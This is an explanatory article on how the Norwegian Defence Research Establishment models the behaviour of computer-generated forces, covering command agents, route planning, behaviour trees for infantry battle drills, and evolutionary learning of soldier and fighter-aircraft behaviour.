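# AI behaviour models for computer-generated forces at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI)

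## What are computer-generated forces, and why does FFI model their behaviour?

Computer-generated forces (CGF) are simulated soldiers, vehicles, aircraft and units controlled wholly or partly by software in a military simulation. Armed forces have used them for decades, mostly for training and decision support. They can play the trainee's own side, the enemy, or bystanders such as civilian air traffic. One entity may represent a single soldier or a whole platoon that moves together.

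The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, known by its Norwegian initials FFI, has worked on the behaviour of computer-generated forces since the early 2010s. It was founded in 1946, answers to the Ministry of Defence, and describes itself as the chief adviser on defence science and technology to the ministry and the armed forces. According to its annual report for 2025, FFI had 903 employees at the end of that year, at Kjeller and in Horten, and worked on 190 research projects. About 80 percent of its work is classified at some level, so its open publications on behaviour models may well cover only part of its work on them.

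### A battalion with too few players

Suppose an army wants to use simulators to train the staff of a battalion, perhaps a dozen officers. If the battalion has four companies, each with three platoons of four armoured vehicles, it has 48 vehicles in total. With a crew of three in each, the exercise needs 144 people in simulators, plus others to play the artillery, the supply trucks and the enemy.

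The usual solution is to have software control the simulated vehicles. The exercise is then a constructive simulation, in which simulated people operate simulated equipment, though real people may still give the orders. (If a real gunner sits in a mock-up turret and aims at a simulated target, the simulation is virtual instead.) *Data-driven behavior modeling for computer generated forces* (Løvlid, Luotsinen et al., 2017), a survey by FFI and its Swedish counterpart FOI, describes the main purpose of CGF in training as reducing the number of people who have to play roles and helping the armed forces get more use out of their training facilities.

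Software replaces the crews, but some CGF still need a human operator. Petty, in *Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems*, counts both automated and semi-automated entities as CGF, and the difference matters a good deal for staffing. With semi-automated forces, the operator gives the orders and the software works out the details. For example, the operator sends a platoon to a hill, and the software handles the driving, the spacing between vehicles and the shooting.

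Alstad, Løvlid and colleagues (2014) described in *Autonomous battalion simulation for training and planning* how operators controlled simulated units in command and staff training at the time. When operators received a task for a company, for example, they worked out what each platoon and smaller unit should do and typed the detailed instructions into the simulation by hand. Armies could not hold such exercises often because each one took so many people. Staffing would be an even bigger obstacle for an army that wanted to run simulations during a real operation to test or rehearse a plan.

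An exercise needs fewer operators when the software can control more of the units' behaviour automatically. In *Modeling Battle Drills for Computer-Generated Forces using Behavior Trees*, Evensen, Stien and Bentsen (2018) set the goal of letting one operator control an entire battalion of manoeuvre forces. Whether that is possible depends on the behaviour model, the part of a simulation that determines what a unit does. Other parts simulate the physics of how the unit moves, senses and shoots.

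### Why behaviour is harder than physics

*Modeling CGF Behavior with Machine Learning Techniques* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2016) likewise separates a simulated unit's physical presence from its behaviour. The physical presence covers the unit's size, shape, manoeuvrability, weapons and sensors. The behaviour usually imitates the doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement of the real unit.

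Engineers have a fairly clear standard for simulating physical performance. They can measure a real tank's top speed on a test track and compare the simulated tank with it. Nobody has a comparable figure for how a platoon leader responds to an ambush. Two competent leaders may respond differently, and the sensible choice depends on the terrain, the orders and what the enemy seems to be doing. Evensen and colleagues call realistic human behaviour, including decision-making and creativity, the hardest and most complex challenge in combat simulation.

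When a behaviour model fails, the result can look plainly silly. Seehuus, Rise and colleagues (2020), in *Cloud-based decision support system for planning military operations*, give the example of a unit that takes up a position in full view of the enemy instead of behind a hilltop. No trained crew would stop there, even though the simulation may model the engine, gun and line of sight correctly. For their planning prototype, Seehuus and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating whole units statistically rather than vehicle by vehicle, which requires less detailed behaviour. However, someone must then validate the statistics, which they considered challenging and had not yet done thoroughly.

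Unrealistic behaviour in a simulation can teach trainees the wrong lesson. Berthling-Hansen, Morch and colleagues point out in *Automating Behaviour Tree Generation for Simulating Troop Movements* that trainees use simulations to build a mental picture of how a situation could play out, and they take that picture into real operations. If the simulated enemy always parks in the open, trainees learn to look for enemies there.

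Unrealistic behaviour can also give an analyst wrong results. If the simulated crew of a new vehicle never uses cover, the vehicle is destroyed early and looks worse than it is. Evensen and colleagues wrote that more detailed terrain, and tactical behaviour good enough to exploit it, could make FFI's simulations more faithful. They expected the two together to give more realistic distances at which units detect and engage each other.

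### Rules by hand

Traditionally, an officer who knows the tactics explains them to a programmer, who turns the explanation into rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Toubman and colleagues called the work painstaking, since each new problem needs its own rules. A half-hour training scenario could take weeks or months to prepare. Ideally the officer would write the behaviour directly, but turning military expertise into a formal model was so difficult that programmers did most of the work when the behaviour was complex.

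The source of the rules also affects how the model behaves. Toubman and colleagues observed that a model built from doctrine tends to perform too well to be realistic, presumably because real soldiers do not follow the manual exactly. A model built from an expert's account reflects that expert's opinions. A finished model does not change until somebody edits it, so a trainee who repeats the exercise may soon know what the enemy will do.

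Toubman and colleagues and Løvlid and colleagues made much the same complaint about rules from experts. Both groups were arguing for machine learning as the alternative, so they had reason to dwell on the drawbacks of writing behaviour by hand. Evensen and colleagues still wrote it by hand, but in another form, and reported very good experiences, so part of the problem was the form the rules had usually taken.

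### Finite state machines

That form was the finite state machine, a behaviour model made of states and rules for moving between them. Evensen and colleagues describe it as the long-dominant technique for CGF.

A tank in the battalion can be modelled with four states: advancing, halted, engaging and withdrawing. One rule moves it from advancing to engaging when an enemy comes within range, and another moves it from engaging to withdrawing when ammunition runs low. The tank is always in exactly one state, and only the rules that lead out of that state apply. A programmer can draw the states and rules as a diagram on a sheet of paper, and an officer can check each arrow. This approach works well for well-defined doctrinal behaviour of limited complexity.

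It works less well once several things can be true at the same time. The tank may or may not be moving. It may or may not be under fire, and it may or may not have radio contact with its platoon leader. In a plain state machine, every combination that calls for its own response needs its own state. With *n* independent yes/no conditions there are 2^*n* combinations, so three conditions give 8, and ten give

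2^10 = 1,024.

An eleventh condition doubles the number of states to 2,048. The number of possible transitions grows faster. With ten conditions, each of the 1,024 states could in principle lead to any of the 1,023 others, which makes 1,047,552 possible transitions.

Programmers don't have to draw a million arrows between states, because many combinations of conditions never occur and many others call for the same response. But they do have to work out which combinations are safe to ignore, and adding a condition can mean checking the whole machine again. Nesting small state machines inside larger ones helps limit the number of arrows. The behaviour module available for VR-Forces, a commercial simulator that FFI uses, worked this way in 2015.

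FFI later adopted behaviour trees, which are hierarchies of tasks. Evensen and colleagues note that a state machine can in theory represent any behaviour that a behaviour tree can. However, state machines are difficult to maintain and extend, especially for people who need to change behaviour often.

### What the users need

The NATO research group IST-121 RTG-060, which studied machine learning for autonomous computer-generated entities, tried to set out what behaviour models should offer the people who work with them. It began with a review of techniques in 2013 and ran as a task group from 2014 to 2016, with specialists from the Netherlands, Sweden, France, Canada, Norway and Slovakia. Toubman and colleagues presented their paper from this work at a simulation conference in Orlando in late 2015. Rikke Amilde Løvlid was the co-author from FFI.

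The paper distinguishes five kinds of user. The training instructor decides what the trainees should learn and which events will help them learn it. The modeller writes the algorithms, and the scenario developer combines them into plans and triggers for a particular exercise. The CGF operator directs the forces while the simulation runs, and the trainee interacts with them.

For these users the paper sets nine requirements, here in plain words:

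| Requirement | What it asks of the behaviour model or the method that produces it |
|---|---|
| Speed | Produce behaviour quickly, possibly while the exercise is running |
| Effectiveness | Behave sensibly even while still learning |
| Robustness | Cope with chance and unexpected events |
| Efficiency | Improve after only a few encounters with the human participant |
| Clarity | Let human operators understand the behaviour |
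| Variety | Avoid repetition, which bores trainees or makes them suspicious |
| Consistency | Need about the same number of encounters to adapt, whatever the human does |
| Scalability | Match the skill of the human participant |
| Transfer of control | Let an instructor or operator take over a unit without a break in its behaviour |

The first eight come from a list that Pieter Spronck and colleagues drew up in 2006 for video games that adapt to the player. Toubman and colleagues thought the list seemed to fit training too, and added the ninth because instructors regularly take over a simulated unit during an exercise. They did not test the list in an experiment, and described their paper as essentially a call for further development.

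It comes from games, so it best serves the trainee, who needs a credible opponent that varies its tactics and is neither hopeless nor unbeatable. An instructor may want something more specific, such as an enemy that forces the trainees to practise a certain drill, or friendly units that perform at about the trainees' level.

FFI's analysts have different needs from instructors. *webSAF* (Evensen, Selvaag and colleagues, 2019) describes detailed simulations of battalion and brigade operations that compare land forces with different equipment, organisation or operational concepts. For this, an analyst needs to change a platoon's tactics easily, run the battle again and see what difference the change made. An enemy that adjusts to the player's skill would undermine the comparison. If the second brigade did better than the first, nobody could tell whether it was the better brigade or had met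 an easier enemy. Behaviour that is easy to understand is at least as important to analysts as to instructors, since a result is hard to explain without knowing why the units acted as they did.

The two groups also differ in how lifelike each simulated soldier must be. Evensen and colleagues noted in 2018 that purely constructive simulations demand less of each soldier or vehicle than simulations where human players meet them in a virtual world. An officer watching symbols on a map will not notice a soldier's clumsy head movement. For planning, Toubman and colleagues suggested that friendly and enemy forces should each follow their own doctrine.

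Commercial products met these needs only in part. Toubman and colleagues reviewed the simulation packages that armed forces commonly used, including VR-Forces and VBS3, and found none with adequate means of learning behaviour. A 2009 evaluation had the same result. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) still described an increasing need for CGF that can learn, in both training and decision support.

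### The researchers and their simulators

A fairly small group at FFI has done the published work. Løvlid co-wrote the early reports on simulating a battalion and later turned to learning behaviour from data. Per-Idar Evensen, who joined FFI in 2006, works with research engineer Håvard Stien and former tank commander Dan Helge Bentsen to model land operations for analysis and experiments. Rikke Amilde Seehuus is the first author of the 2020 report on planning and, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Autonomy in Military Operations*, leads FFI's research on autonomous systems.

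A separate group works on air combat. It includes Andreas Strand, a statistician by training, and Patrick Gorton, who works on behaviour models for training and decision support (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*). Karsten Brathen, a chief scientist, has worked in defence research for more than 40 years and represented Norway in NATO's modelling and simulation group for many years (Strand and Brathen, 2024, *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*).

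FFI mostly builds on existing simulators. Evensen and colleagues described a set-up in 2018 that uses two of them. Virtual Battlespace (VBS), a game-based simulator from Bohemia Interactive Simulations, simulates ground combat, while VR-Forces, from the company MAK, simulates aircraft and air defence. For experiments with fighter pilots' behaviour, FFI has used the Next Generation Threat System (NGTS).

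These products supply the physics and a set of simple actions. In 2015, VR-Forces came with tasks such as moving along a route or to a location, and users could script more. A battalion commander gives broader orders, such as to seize a crossing or support another unit by fire, and a human operator or additional software has to turn them into routes, positions and targets. FFI has built such software, called command agents, which act as the commanders between the battalion commander and the individual vehicles.

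## How does FFI write behaviour models by hand?

FFI's researchers have written behaviour models by hand at two levels. Command agents divide a battalion's order into tasks for smaller units. Behaviour trees, which FFI began using a few years later, control what squads, soldiers and vehicles do once they have a task.

### From a battalion order to a moving vehicle

In *Modelling battle command with context-based reasoning*, Løvlid, Alstad and colleagues (2013) describe command agents meant to carry out a higher-level order without an operator and to respond to unplanned events according to doctrine. They put the tactical knowledge in a program separate from the commercial simulator. The agents in this program form a hierarchy that mirrors the battalion's leaders and staffs.

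Alstad and colleagues built a first version of the whole system and connected it to a command and control information system, the software officers use to draw up orders and follow the battle. An officer enters the order, the friendly units and their starting positions in this software. The agents then receive the order in Coalition Battle Management Language, a standard still under development at the time for orders that a program can interpret without ambiguity.

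The agent at the top turns the order into tasks for its subordinates. If the order is to seize a river crossing, it might send one company to a ridge to give supporting fire and another to the crossing. Each company agent divides its task among its platoons. The agents at the bottom give the simulator instructions it can carry out, such as a route to follow. Reports come back to the command system, which can display both the true situation and the situation as the units perceive it.

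A company agent therefore never drives or shoots. It commands and coordinates its subordinates, reports to its superior and communicates with agents at its own level (Løvlid, Bruvoll and colleagues, 2017, *Modeling the behavior of a hierarchy of command agents with context-based reasoning*). In the river example, before the company at the crossing moves, it needs to hear that the company on the ridge is in position.

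### One context at a time

The agents choose their actions by context-based reasoning. Avelino Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida and a co-author of the 2017 article, developed the method in the 1990s. It is based on the observation that people use only a small part of their knowledge at any moment. Someone driving a car, for example, uses their knowledge of traffic rules but not of their job or holiday plans.

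*Modeling Human Actions through Context* (Gonzalez, 2017) describes how a program can work in the same way. The programmer divides the agent's knowledge into contexts. A mission context holds the objective, the constraints and a list of the other contexts the mission may require. A major context, such as driving on a country road, controls the agent while it is active, and exactly one is active at any time. It can use minor contexts for shorter actions, such as overtaking, and several major contexts can share the same minor context.

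Each major context contains instructions for what to do and rules for recognising when the context applies. When the agent turns off a motorway into a city street, a transition rule should deactivate the motorway context and activate the city one. Without that rule, the agent keeps driving at 75 miles per hour in the city.

The programmer also decides which contexts can follow which, so the agent has few alternatives to check. For example, a unit at a base far behind the front does not have to look for signs of an ambush, as it would in enemy territory. Gonzalez concedes that limiting the alternatives can lead to disastrous surprises, as it can in the real world.

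In the usual version of context-based reasoning, the programmer must define every transition in advance, which Gonzalez admits can be burdensome. Each context must also be complete, because a second major context cannot fill its gaps. The method therefore requires some of the same bookkeeping that makes finite state machines hard to maintain, although one context can cover far more behaviour than a simple state.

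Researchers had used the method for single agents or for two agents working together before FFI took it up. In 2013, Løvlid and colleagues described three new problems in applying it to a battalion: what counts as a context for an agent that mostly gives orders, how such an agent plans, and how a task at one level becomes tasks at the next. They modelled an example operation with the help of military experts and concluded that the method seemed well suited. The model looked easy to extend and easy for officers to understand and check.

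FFI also exchanged ideas with the Dutch research organisation TNO, which was building command agents on a different principle. *Battle Management Language capable Computer Generated Forces*, a paper on the joint work, describes TNO's agents as using the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans it has committed to.

Alstad and colleagues demonstrated the battalion system to military experts, who generally responded positively. The later article describes a test in which the agents interpreted a battalion order, planned how to carry it out and executed the plan in a simulator. These trials showed that the system could turn an order into vehicle movements. They could not show how many operators the system would save in a real exercise, or how often a good commander would have made the same choices. To find out, FFI would have had to compare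 the agents with a human staff given the same orders.

### Choosing a route

Even a sensible order can produce silly behaviour if the vehicle takes the wrong road. FFI and Sweden's FOI worked on this problem together from 2014 to 2018. Tolt, Hedström and Asprusten (2019), in *Automatic path planning for improved combat simulation*, describe the resulting route planner for fighting vehicles. The shortest route, or the fastest, is often a poor one in combat, so the planner gives each stretch of ground a cost that depends on several things at once:

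- **Accessibility:** how likely the vehicle is to get stuck or damaged
- **Time:** how long the stretch takes on that type of terrain
- **Cover:** how well the ground protects the vehicle from enemy fire
- **Visual concealment:** how hard the vehicle is to spot
- **Acoustic concealment:** how far away the enemy could hear it
- **Threat:** whether it would be within range of the weapons or sensors of known enemies

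The planner calculates visual concealment from the terrain and vegetation in eight sectors around each point. This requires only the enemy's rough direction, so the planner can be used on reconnaissance missions, when the enemy's exact position is unknown.

The cost of moving from point *i* to point *j* is

C(i, j) = d(i, j) × [Σ 2^(p_k) × w_k(i, j)] / [Σ 2^(p_k)]

Here d is the distance, w_k is the cost of the stretch in category *k*, and p_k is the priority of that category, between 0 and 10. Both sums run over all the categories. Because the priority is an exponent, raising it by one doubles the category's weight relative to the others.

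Suppose a vehicle can take 1,000 metres of open road or a 1,400-metre detour through forest, and only time and concealment matter. Each metre of road has a penalty of 1 for time and 5 for concealment, and each metre of forest has penalties of 2 and 1. If time has priority 3 and concealment priority 1, their weights are 8 and 2. The total penalty is then 1,000 × (8 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 1,800 for the road and 1,400 × (8 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 2,520 for the forest, so the vehicle takes the road. If the two priorities are swapped, the totals are 4,200 for the road and 1,680 for the forest, so the vehicle takes the forest detour.

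Tolt and colleagues combined these numbers into profiles with names such as "move", "move cautiously", "reconnoitre", "attack" and "hasty attack", so users do not have to set the numbers themselves. A command agent can pick a profile to suit its context, such as "move" for an administrative march or "reconnoitre" for scouting. In the final demonstration, in March 2018, simulated forces took a quick route while they knew of no enemy, then switched to a slower, safer one when they detected enemy forces.

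The researchers had taken the planner to military experts two years earlier, in workshops at Kjeller and at Skövde in Sweden. The experts received tasks from a fictional operation around the Norwegian town of Larvik and drew their own routes on paper maps. The researchers then tried to produce similar routes with the planner. Tolt and colleagues concluded that their work was heading in the right direction and that the planner was useful for showing options, but they gave no figure for how closely the routes matched.

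The experts also wanted the planner to account for artillery, uncertainty about the enemy's position, and how much risk the commander would accept. They wanted it to find vantage points from which a vehicle could observe or attack and then quickly return to cover. These are not always the highest points, which are also the most predictable. When planning an operation, the experts thought mainly about such waypoints and cared less about the route between them, which the planner could already find.

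Tolt and colleagues wrote that the method had been validated only "on a conceptual level". Nobody had driven the suggested routes to see whether a crew would choose them in the actual terrain.

### How a behaviour tree works

Command agents and a route planner can get a platoon to the right position, but its soldiers and vehicles also have to react when they come under fire. FFI turned to behaviour trees for this. Game developers had made the technique popular, beginning with *Halo 2* in 2004. Evensen and colleagues adopted it for ground forces in the simulator VBS, whose AI framework, VBS Control, uses behaviour trees.

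A behaviour tree is a diagram of connected nodes, with the root at the top. The nodes at the bottom, the leaves, check facts or perform actions. The nodes above them determine which leaves run, and in what order. The program starts at the root and works downwards, taking the branches from left to right. Each node it runs returns one of three results to its parent, the node above it: success, failure, or running, which means the task needs more time.

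| Node | What it does | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Runs its children from left to right until one succeeds | One child succeeds | Every child fails |
| Sequence | Runs its children from left to right until one fails | Every child succeeds | One child fails |
| Parallel | Runs all its children at the same time | Every child succeeds | One child fails, which stops the rest |
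| Condition | Checks a fact about the simulated world | The fact is true | The fact is false |
| Action | Changes something in the simulated world | The action is complete | The action is impossible |
| Decorator | Changes how its only child behaves | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

A selector suits alternative ways of reaching one goal, and a sequence suits steps that must happen in order. Decorators include the inverter, which swaps success and failure, and the repeater, which runs its child a set number of times or until a condition holds. A condition returns success or failure immediately and never returns "running", while an action such as walking across a field may return "running" hundreds of times.

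The program usually starts again from the root at every time step, even if an action is still running. This lets a simulated soldier stop what he is doing when something more urgent comes up. Modellers put urgent behaviour on the left of the tree, where the program reaches it first, and the default behaviour on the far right. A soldier may have to wait a full time step before he can react, so Evensen and colleagues recommend a time step no longer than a human reaction time, usually 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

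Nodes share data such as enemy positions by reading from and writing to a common store, called a blackboard, rather than passing it directly to each other. Every node can therefore have the same simple connection to its parent, and a modeller can move a branch to another part of the tree, or to another tree, without rewiring it.

Evensen and colleagues illustrate all this with a small tree for moving into a room. A selector at the top has two sequences below it. The left sequence has a condition, "door open?", followed by the action "move into room". The right sequence has three actions: "move to door", "open door" and "move into room".

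If the door is open, the condition succeeds and the agent starts walking in. The action returns "running" at each step until the agent is inside, then returns "success". This result passes up through the sequence and the selector to the root, and the right-hand sequence never runs.

If the door is closed, the condition fails, and so does the left sequence. The selector moves on to the right sequence, and the agent walks to the door. At the next time step, the program starts from the root again. If the door is still closed, the agent continues walking to it. If somebody else has opened the door in the meantime, the condition succeeds and the agent goes straight in. If the door is locked, "open door" fails, which makes the right sequence fail too. The selector has no other branches to run, so the whole tree returns failure. A larger tree could then send the agent to a window.

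### From field manual to behaviour tree

By 2018, Evensen and colleagues were building a library of such trees for the battle drills of mechanised infantry platoons. A battle drill is a standard response that soldiers practise until they can do it without discussion. The library was to cover soldiers on foot, infantry fighting vehicles and tanks, with separate models for each side in a wargame because the two sides usually follow different doctrines.

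FFI's worked example is the drill for an infantry squad that runs into an enemy, taken from an unclassified 2014 Norwegian Army manual. Soldier 1, the scout, sees the enemy ahead, fires a burst, shouts "Contact front!" and looks for cover while firing single shots. Soldier 2, the squad leader, moves to one side, gives covering fire and shouts "Covering!", and the rest of the squad forms a line on the other side.

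Soldier 1 can now fall back. The two of them leapfrog to the rear, one moving while the other fires. Once they have passed Soldier 3, the squad splits into two fireteams that leapfrog in the same way until the squad can break contact and move into cover.

Evensen and colleagues modelled this drill with one tree for the squad and others for individual soldiers, such as Soldier 1. The squad's tree gives orders by assigning trees to the soldiers, who report back by message. The squad's tree would normally be a branch of a larger tree for a squad on the move, so a squad following a route can start the drill when it meets the enemy.

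Much of the manual's text is easy to translate into nodes. Soldier 1 shoots, shouts and seeks cover at the same time, which a parallel node can handle. He falls back only after Soldier 2 starts giving covering fire, so a sequence can put that condition before the withdrawal. A repeater can keep the fireteams leapfrogging until the squad can break contact.

But the modeller has to make some decisions that the drill description leaves to the soldiers. For example, the squad leader may go right or left, and a program needs a rule for choosing.

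The squad has its own tree, separate from the soldiers' trees. Evensen and colleagues found this better than putting the coordination in the squad leader's tree, because all the soldiers can then have the same tree and the squad keeps working if its leader dies. The simulated squad will not hesitate while someone else takes charge, as a real one might well do, unless the modeller builds in a delay.

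The researchers began with simple actions, combined them into drills for one soldier or vehicle, and then built the trees for squads and platoons. The first trees took a lot of work, but later ones could reuse their branches, and improving a shared branch improved every tree that contained it. Operators were to give orders to squads and platoons through a web interface, later named webSAF. The researchers planned to add drills for whole companies so that operators could give broader orders.

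### Where behaviour trees run into trouble

Evensen and colleagues had worked with behaviour trees for almost two years when they wrote the paper. They found behaviour trees somewhat harder to learn than finite state machines, and most online tutorials gave few examples of how to build a working tree. They also described several limits of the technique itself.

An ordinary selector always tries its options in the same order. If a squad could sensibly go round either side of a hill and left comes first in the order, it will go left whenever it can. A modeller can randomise the order, which makes the squad less predictable but doesn't improve its choices. A utility selector collects a score from each option and tries the highest first. This takes extra computing at every time step, and somebody has to decide how to calculate the scores.

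Trees are also clumsy for behaviour that depends on a lasting state. For example, a platoon may need to respond to the same event quite differently on a road march than in a defensive position. The proposed solution gives each state its own tree and uses a small finite state machine to switch between them. The modeller then has to maintain two kinds of model, but the state machine should stay manageable if it has only a few states.

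Large trees can also be slow, because the program returns to the root at every step for every soldier and vehicle. The average work per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, provided that each leaf is quick to run, but Evensen and colleagues expected very large trees to eventually cause problems, especially in simulations with many units. Control nodes with memory can skip children that have already finished, but the soldier then reacts less readily to changes. Evensen and colleagues judged such nodes unsuitable for dynamic and unpredictable environments, which include battlefields.

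Starting from the root also causes abrupt jumps between branches. A soldier may be crawling forward with orders to hold fire when the situation changes and a very different branch takes over. If nothing resets his posture and orders, he may crawl through an assault without shooting. Evensen and colleagues therefore advise setting everything up again at the start of each branch, which means more nodes to write and run. When soldiers still behaved wrongly, the researchers used the editor's debugger to step through the tree.

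### Checking that the behaviour looks right

Evensen and colleagues planned to check the library by face validation, in which experts watch the simulated units and judge whether they behave as real ones would. Officers and other military experts would do this first, and the players in FFI's wargames would continue it whenever they used the models. The researchers expected to make many corrections at the start.

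Face validation is good at catching obvious mistakes, such as a tank stopping on a skyline, which an experienced tank commander will notice at once. It is much less useful for checking whether a squad breaks contact at the right moment or loses a realistic number of soldiers, because an officer who has watched a few runs has little to compare them with. For FFI's analysts, who compare whole brigades, errors in timing or losses could matter more than an odd-looking halt.

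By 2018 the researchers had shown the models to Norwegian Army officers several times and received very positive feedback. The Army was also interested in using them in other simulators. In principle, a drill can be moved to any simulator that supports behaviour trees, with only the leaves of the tree rewritten. Evensen and colleagues suggested that NATO countries and their partners could share drills this way, since their doctrines are mostly similar.

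However, the library was still far from complete, and the formal validation had not yet taken place. FFI does not appear to have published the validation results since, or to have said how much of the library is finished.

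## Can the behaviour be learned from data instead?

By 2015, FFI was also studying data-driven behaviour modelling, which uses machine learning instead of an expert's rules to produce the behaviour model. A simulated soldier can learn from observation, by imitating recorded examples, or by trial and error, trying different actions and keeping those that score well. A modeller can also combine the two, for instance by having the soldier imitate first and then improve by trial and error.

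Kamrani, Luotsinen and Løvlid (2016) applied the approach to infantry in *Learning objective agent behavior using a data-driven modeling approach*. Their simulated soldiers learned bounding overwatch, in which some advance while others stay ready to fire. Separate models learned when to move, where to aim and whether to stand or kneel, and the researchers combined these models by hand.

In their 2017 survey, Løvlid and colleagues said they believed learned behaviour would take less work and be closer to what real soldiers do, but they had no measurements to support this. They also saw obstacles, which Gorton, Strand and Brathen later summarised: data may be scarce, noisy or incomplete, and a learned model's decisions can be hard to interpret.

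### Evolving a soldier who follows another

In a 2018 experiment, Løvlid and three colleagues from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), including Berthling-Hansen, tried to avoid the problem of interpretation. They had the computer learn a behaviour tree, the same kind of model that FFI's researchers were writing by hand. The computer used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by selection, recombination and random change.

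In the task, one simulated soldier had to follow another in VR-Forces. The soldier in front walked a fixed route and stopped at certain points. The researchers wrote a behaviour tree for the follower by hand and recorded how he moved in two scenarios with different terrain, one lasting about 18 minutes and the other about 12. The algorithm then had to find a tree that produced the same behaviour. Because the researchers had written the original tree, they could compare the algorithm's result with it.

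The algorithm could build trees of 3 to 12 nodes, using selectors, sequences and five kinds of leaf. Three kinds were actions (move towards the target, turn towards it, or wait), and two were conditions that checked whether the target was within a certain distance and whether it was approaching.

To recombine two trees, the algorithm picked a random branch in each. It then copied the first tree and put the second tree's branch where the first tree's branch had been. There were also six kinds of mutation:

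- Add a random branch.
- Remove a random branch.
- Discard everything except one branch, which becomes the whole tree.
- Replace a node with another of the same type, such as a selector with a sequence.
- Swap two nodes that have the same parent.
- Change a number inside a leaf, such as the distance in a condition.

All six were equally likely at first. In later generations, the algorithm was less likely to add branches or discard most of a tree and more likely to change numbers, so the search moved from large changes towards fine-tuning.

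To score a tree, the researchers ran it in both scenarios and compared the distance between follower and target with the recorded distance:

Fitness = (1/n) × Σ (d_example − d_tree)²

Here n is the number of time steps, and a lower score is better. Suppose the recorded distances at three steps are 30, 31 and 32 metres. A tree that gives 32, 33 and 34 metres is wrong by 2 metres each time and scores (4 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4. A tree that gives 30, 31 and 38 metres is right twice and then wrong by 6 metres, so it scores (0 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 12. The errors add up to 6 metres in both cases, but squaring them penalises the single large error more. The formula ignores direction, so a follower who walks ahead of his target at the right distance gets a perfect score.

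The algorithm had three objectives: a low score in the first scenario, a low score in the second, and few nodes. The third was meant to stop trees from growing useless branches. One tree counted as strictly better than another only if it was better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. A small, rough tree could therefore survive alongside a larger, more accurate one.

The population was 10 trees, and the algorithm ran for 30 generations. Berthling-Hansen and colleagues picked out two trees from the last generation, and they also ran their own hand-written tree again several times:

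| Tree | Score in scenario 1 | Score in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved, 3 nodes | 219 | 114 |
| Evolved, 7 nodes | 84 | 5 |
| Hand-written original, run again | 0 to 40 | 0 to 9 |

The original tree did not always score 0, even though it was being compared with itself, because VR-Forces was not deterministic. The same tree in the same scenario could send the follower along a slightly different path. The researchers suspected that the simulation kept running while the software calculated routes, so units started moving at different moments.

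In the second scenario, the 7-node tree's score of 5 is within the original's range, so the score cannot distinguish the two. Its score of 84 in the first scenario is more than twice the original's worst result, which suggests a real difference in behaviour. The 3-node tree's scores are both far outside the original's range. The square root of a score gives a typical error in metres. In the first scenario, this is about 15 metres for the 3-node tree and 9 metres for the 7-node tree.

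Chance also affected which trees survived. A mediocre tree could displace a better one by luck, and the survivors' scores are probably a little too high for the same reason. Testing each tree many times would have helped, but one test in the two scenarios took about 18 seconds. At that speed, testing 10 trees in each of 30 generations takes an hour and a half, and testing each tree 20 times would take 30 hours.

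Since the evolved models were behaviour trees, the researchers could read them. The 3-node tree had roughly captured the most important rule, to move only when the target was more than 30 metres away. The 7-node tree also checked whether the target was approaching, using about the same distance and angle as the original. However, it checked the distance twice, against 29.77 and 26.19 metres, with a wait in between, so the follower sometimes moved when he should have stood still. A programmer could correct this fault by hand in a few minutes, whereas in a neural network it would be hard even to find.

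The task was easier than imitating a human player, who might do things that no combination of the five leaves can reproduce. A hand-written tree had produced the example, so the researchers knew a perfect solution existed. The follower also always knew the target's true position, even when a hill or a building would have hidden it. Berthling-Hansen and colleagues expected the follower to behave more like a human if it knew only what it could see or hear over the radio. They wanted to record human players next and to try bounding overwatch with several soldiers.

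The two students in the group, Berthling-Hansen and Morch, also wrote a master's thesis about the system, *Automating Behaviour Modelling for Computer Generated Forces*. They report that the system produced trees "close to identical" to simple observed behaviour. The examples again came from a hand-written tree, and the students left complex behaviour for later work.

### Imitating a fighter pilot

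FFI's air combat group had many of the same problems. In *Imitation learning for modelling air combat behaviour*, Gorton, Asprusten and Bråthen (2023) describe how they evolved behaviour for a simulated fighter aircraft. They chose imitation learning, in which an agent learns to reproduce an expert's behaviour, because an aircraft that learns only to win may fly in ways that would violate any doctrine. Pilots in training get limited use from such an opponent.

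The group would have preferred neural networks, but they lacked the access needed to control aircraft in the Next Generation Threat System (NGTS) from an outside program. They instead used NGTS's built-in format, the behaviour transition network, a diagram of actions and conditions much like a finite state machine. The aircraft carries out one action until a condition leading out of it becomes true, then starts the action that condition leads to. If several conditions lead out of the same action, NGTS checks them in order of priority. An action can also contain its own network, but the group left this out to keep the problem simple.

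There were three scenarios, each with one red and one blue aircraft that started about 113 kilometres apart:

- **Flee:** red flies towards blue, then turns and flees once blue is within range of its missiles.
- **Feint:** red turns away at the same point but soon turns back. It does this three times to tempt blue into wasting missiles, then intercepts.
- **Patrol:** red behaves as in the feint, but blue flies back and forth on a patrol instead of straight ahead.

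The researchers, who were not professional pilots, wrote red's behaviour by hand and recorded the resulting flights as demonstrations. All movement was in two dimensions.

NGTS has more than 400 types of node, and the group let the algorithm choose from eight, with fixed settings. One of these nodes turned the aircraft by 179 degrees, because with 180 it turned left or right arbitrarily. Even with so few nodes there were many possibilities. The hand-written network for the feint had seven actions and eight conditions. With three kinds of action and five kinds of condition to choose from, the same diagram can be filled in

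3^7 × 5^8 ≈ 850 million

ways. At one attempt per second, a random search would take more than 13 years on average to find the original.

Gorton and colleagues searched with NEAT, a genetic algorithm for evolving neural networks, which they modified to produce only valid behaviour transition networks. NEAT starts with very small networks and adds nodes and connections by mutation. It also divides the population into species, so that a new structure competes mainly with similar ones and has time to improve.

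At first, a network's score was the distance between its flight path and the demonstration, added up over the whole flight. Every evolved aircraft flew straight past the enemy. An aircraft had to set its radar to track the enemy before it could detect that the enemy was in range, but doing so did not change its path and so did not improve its score. The researchers added a penalty of 10,000 points for every time step in which the aircraft's radar was in a different state from the demonstrator's. The aircraft then learned to flee after about 12 hours of computing, or 25 days of simulated flying.

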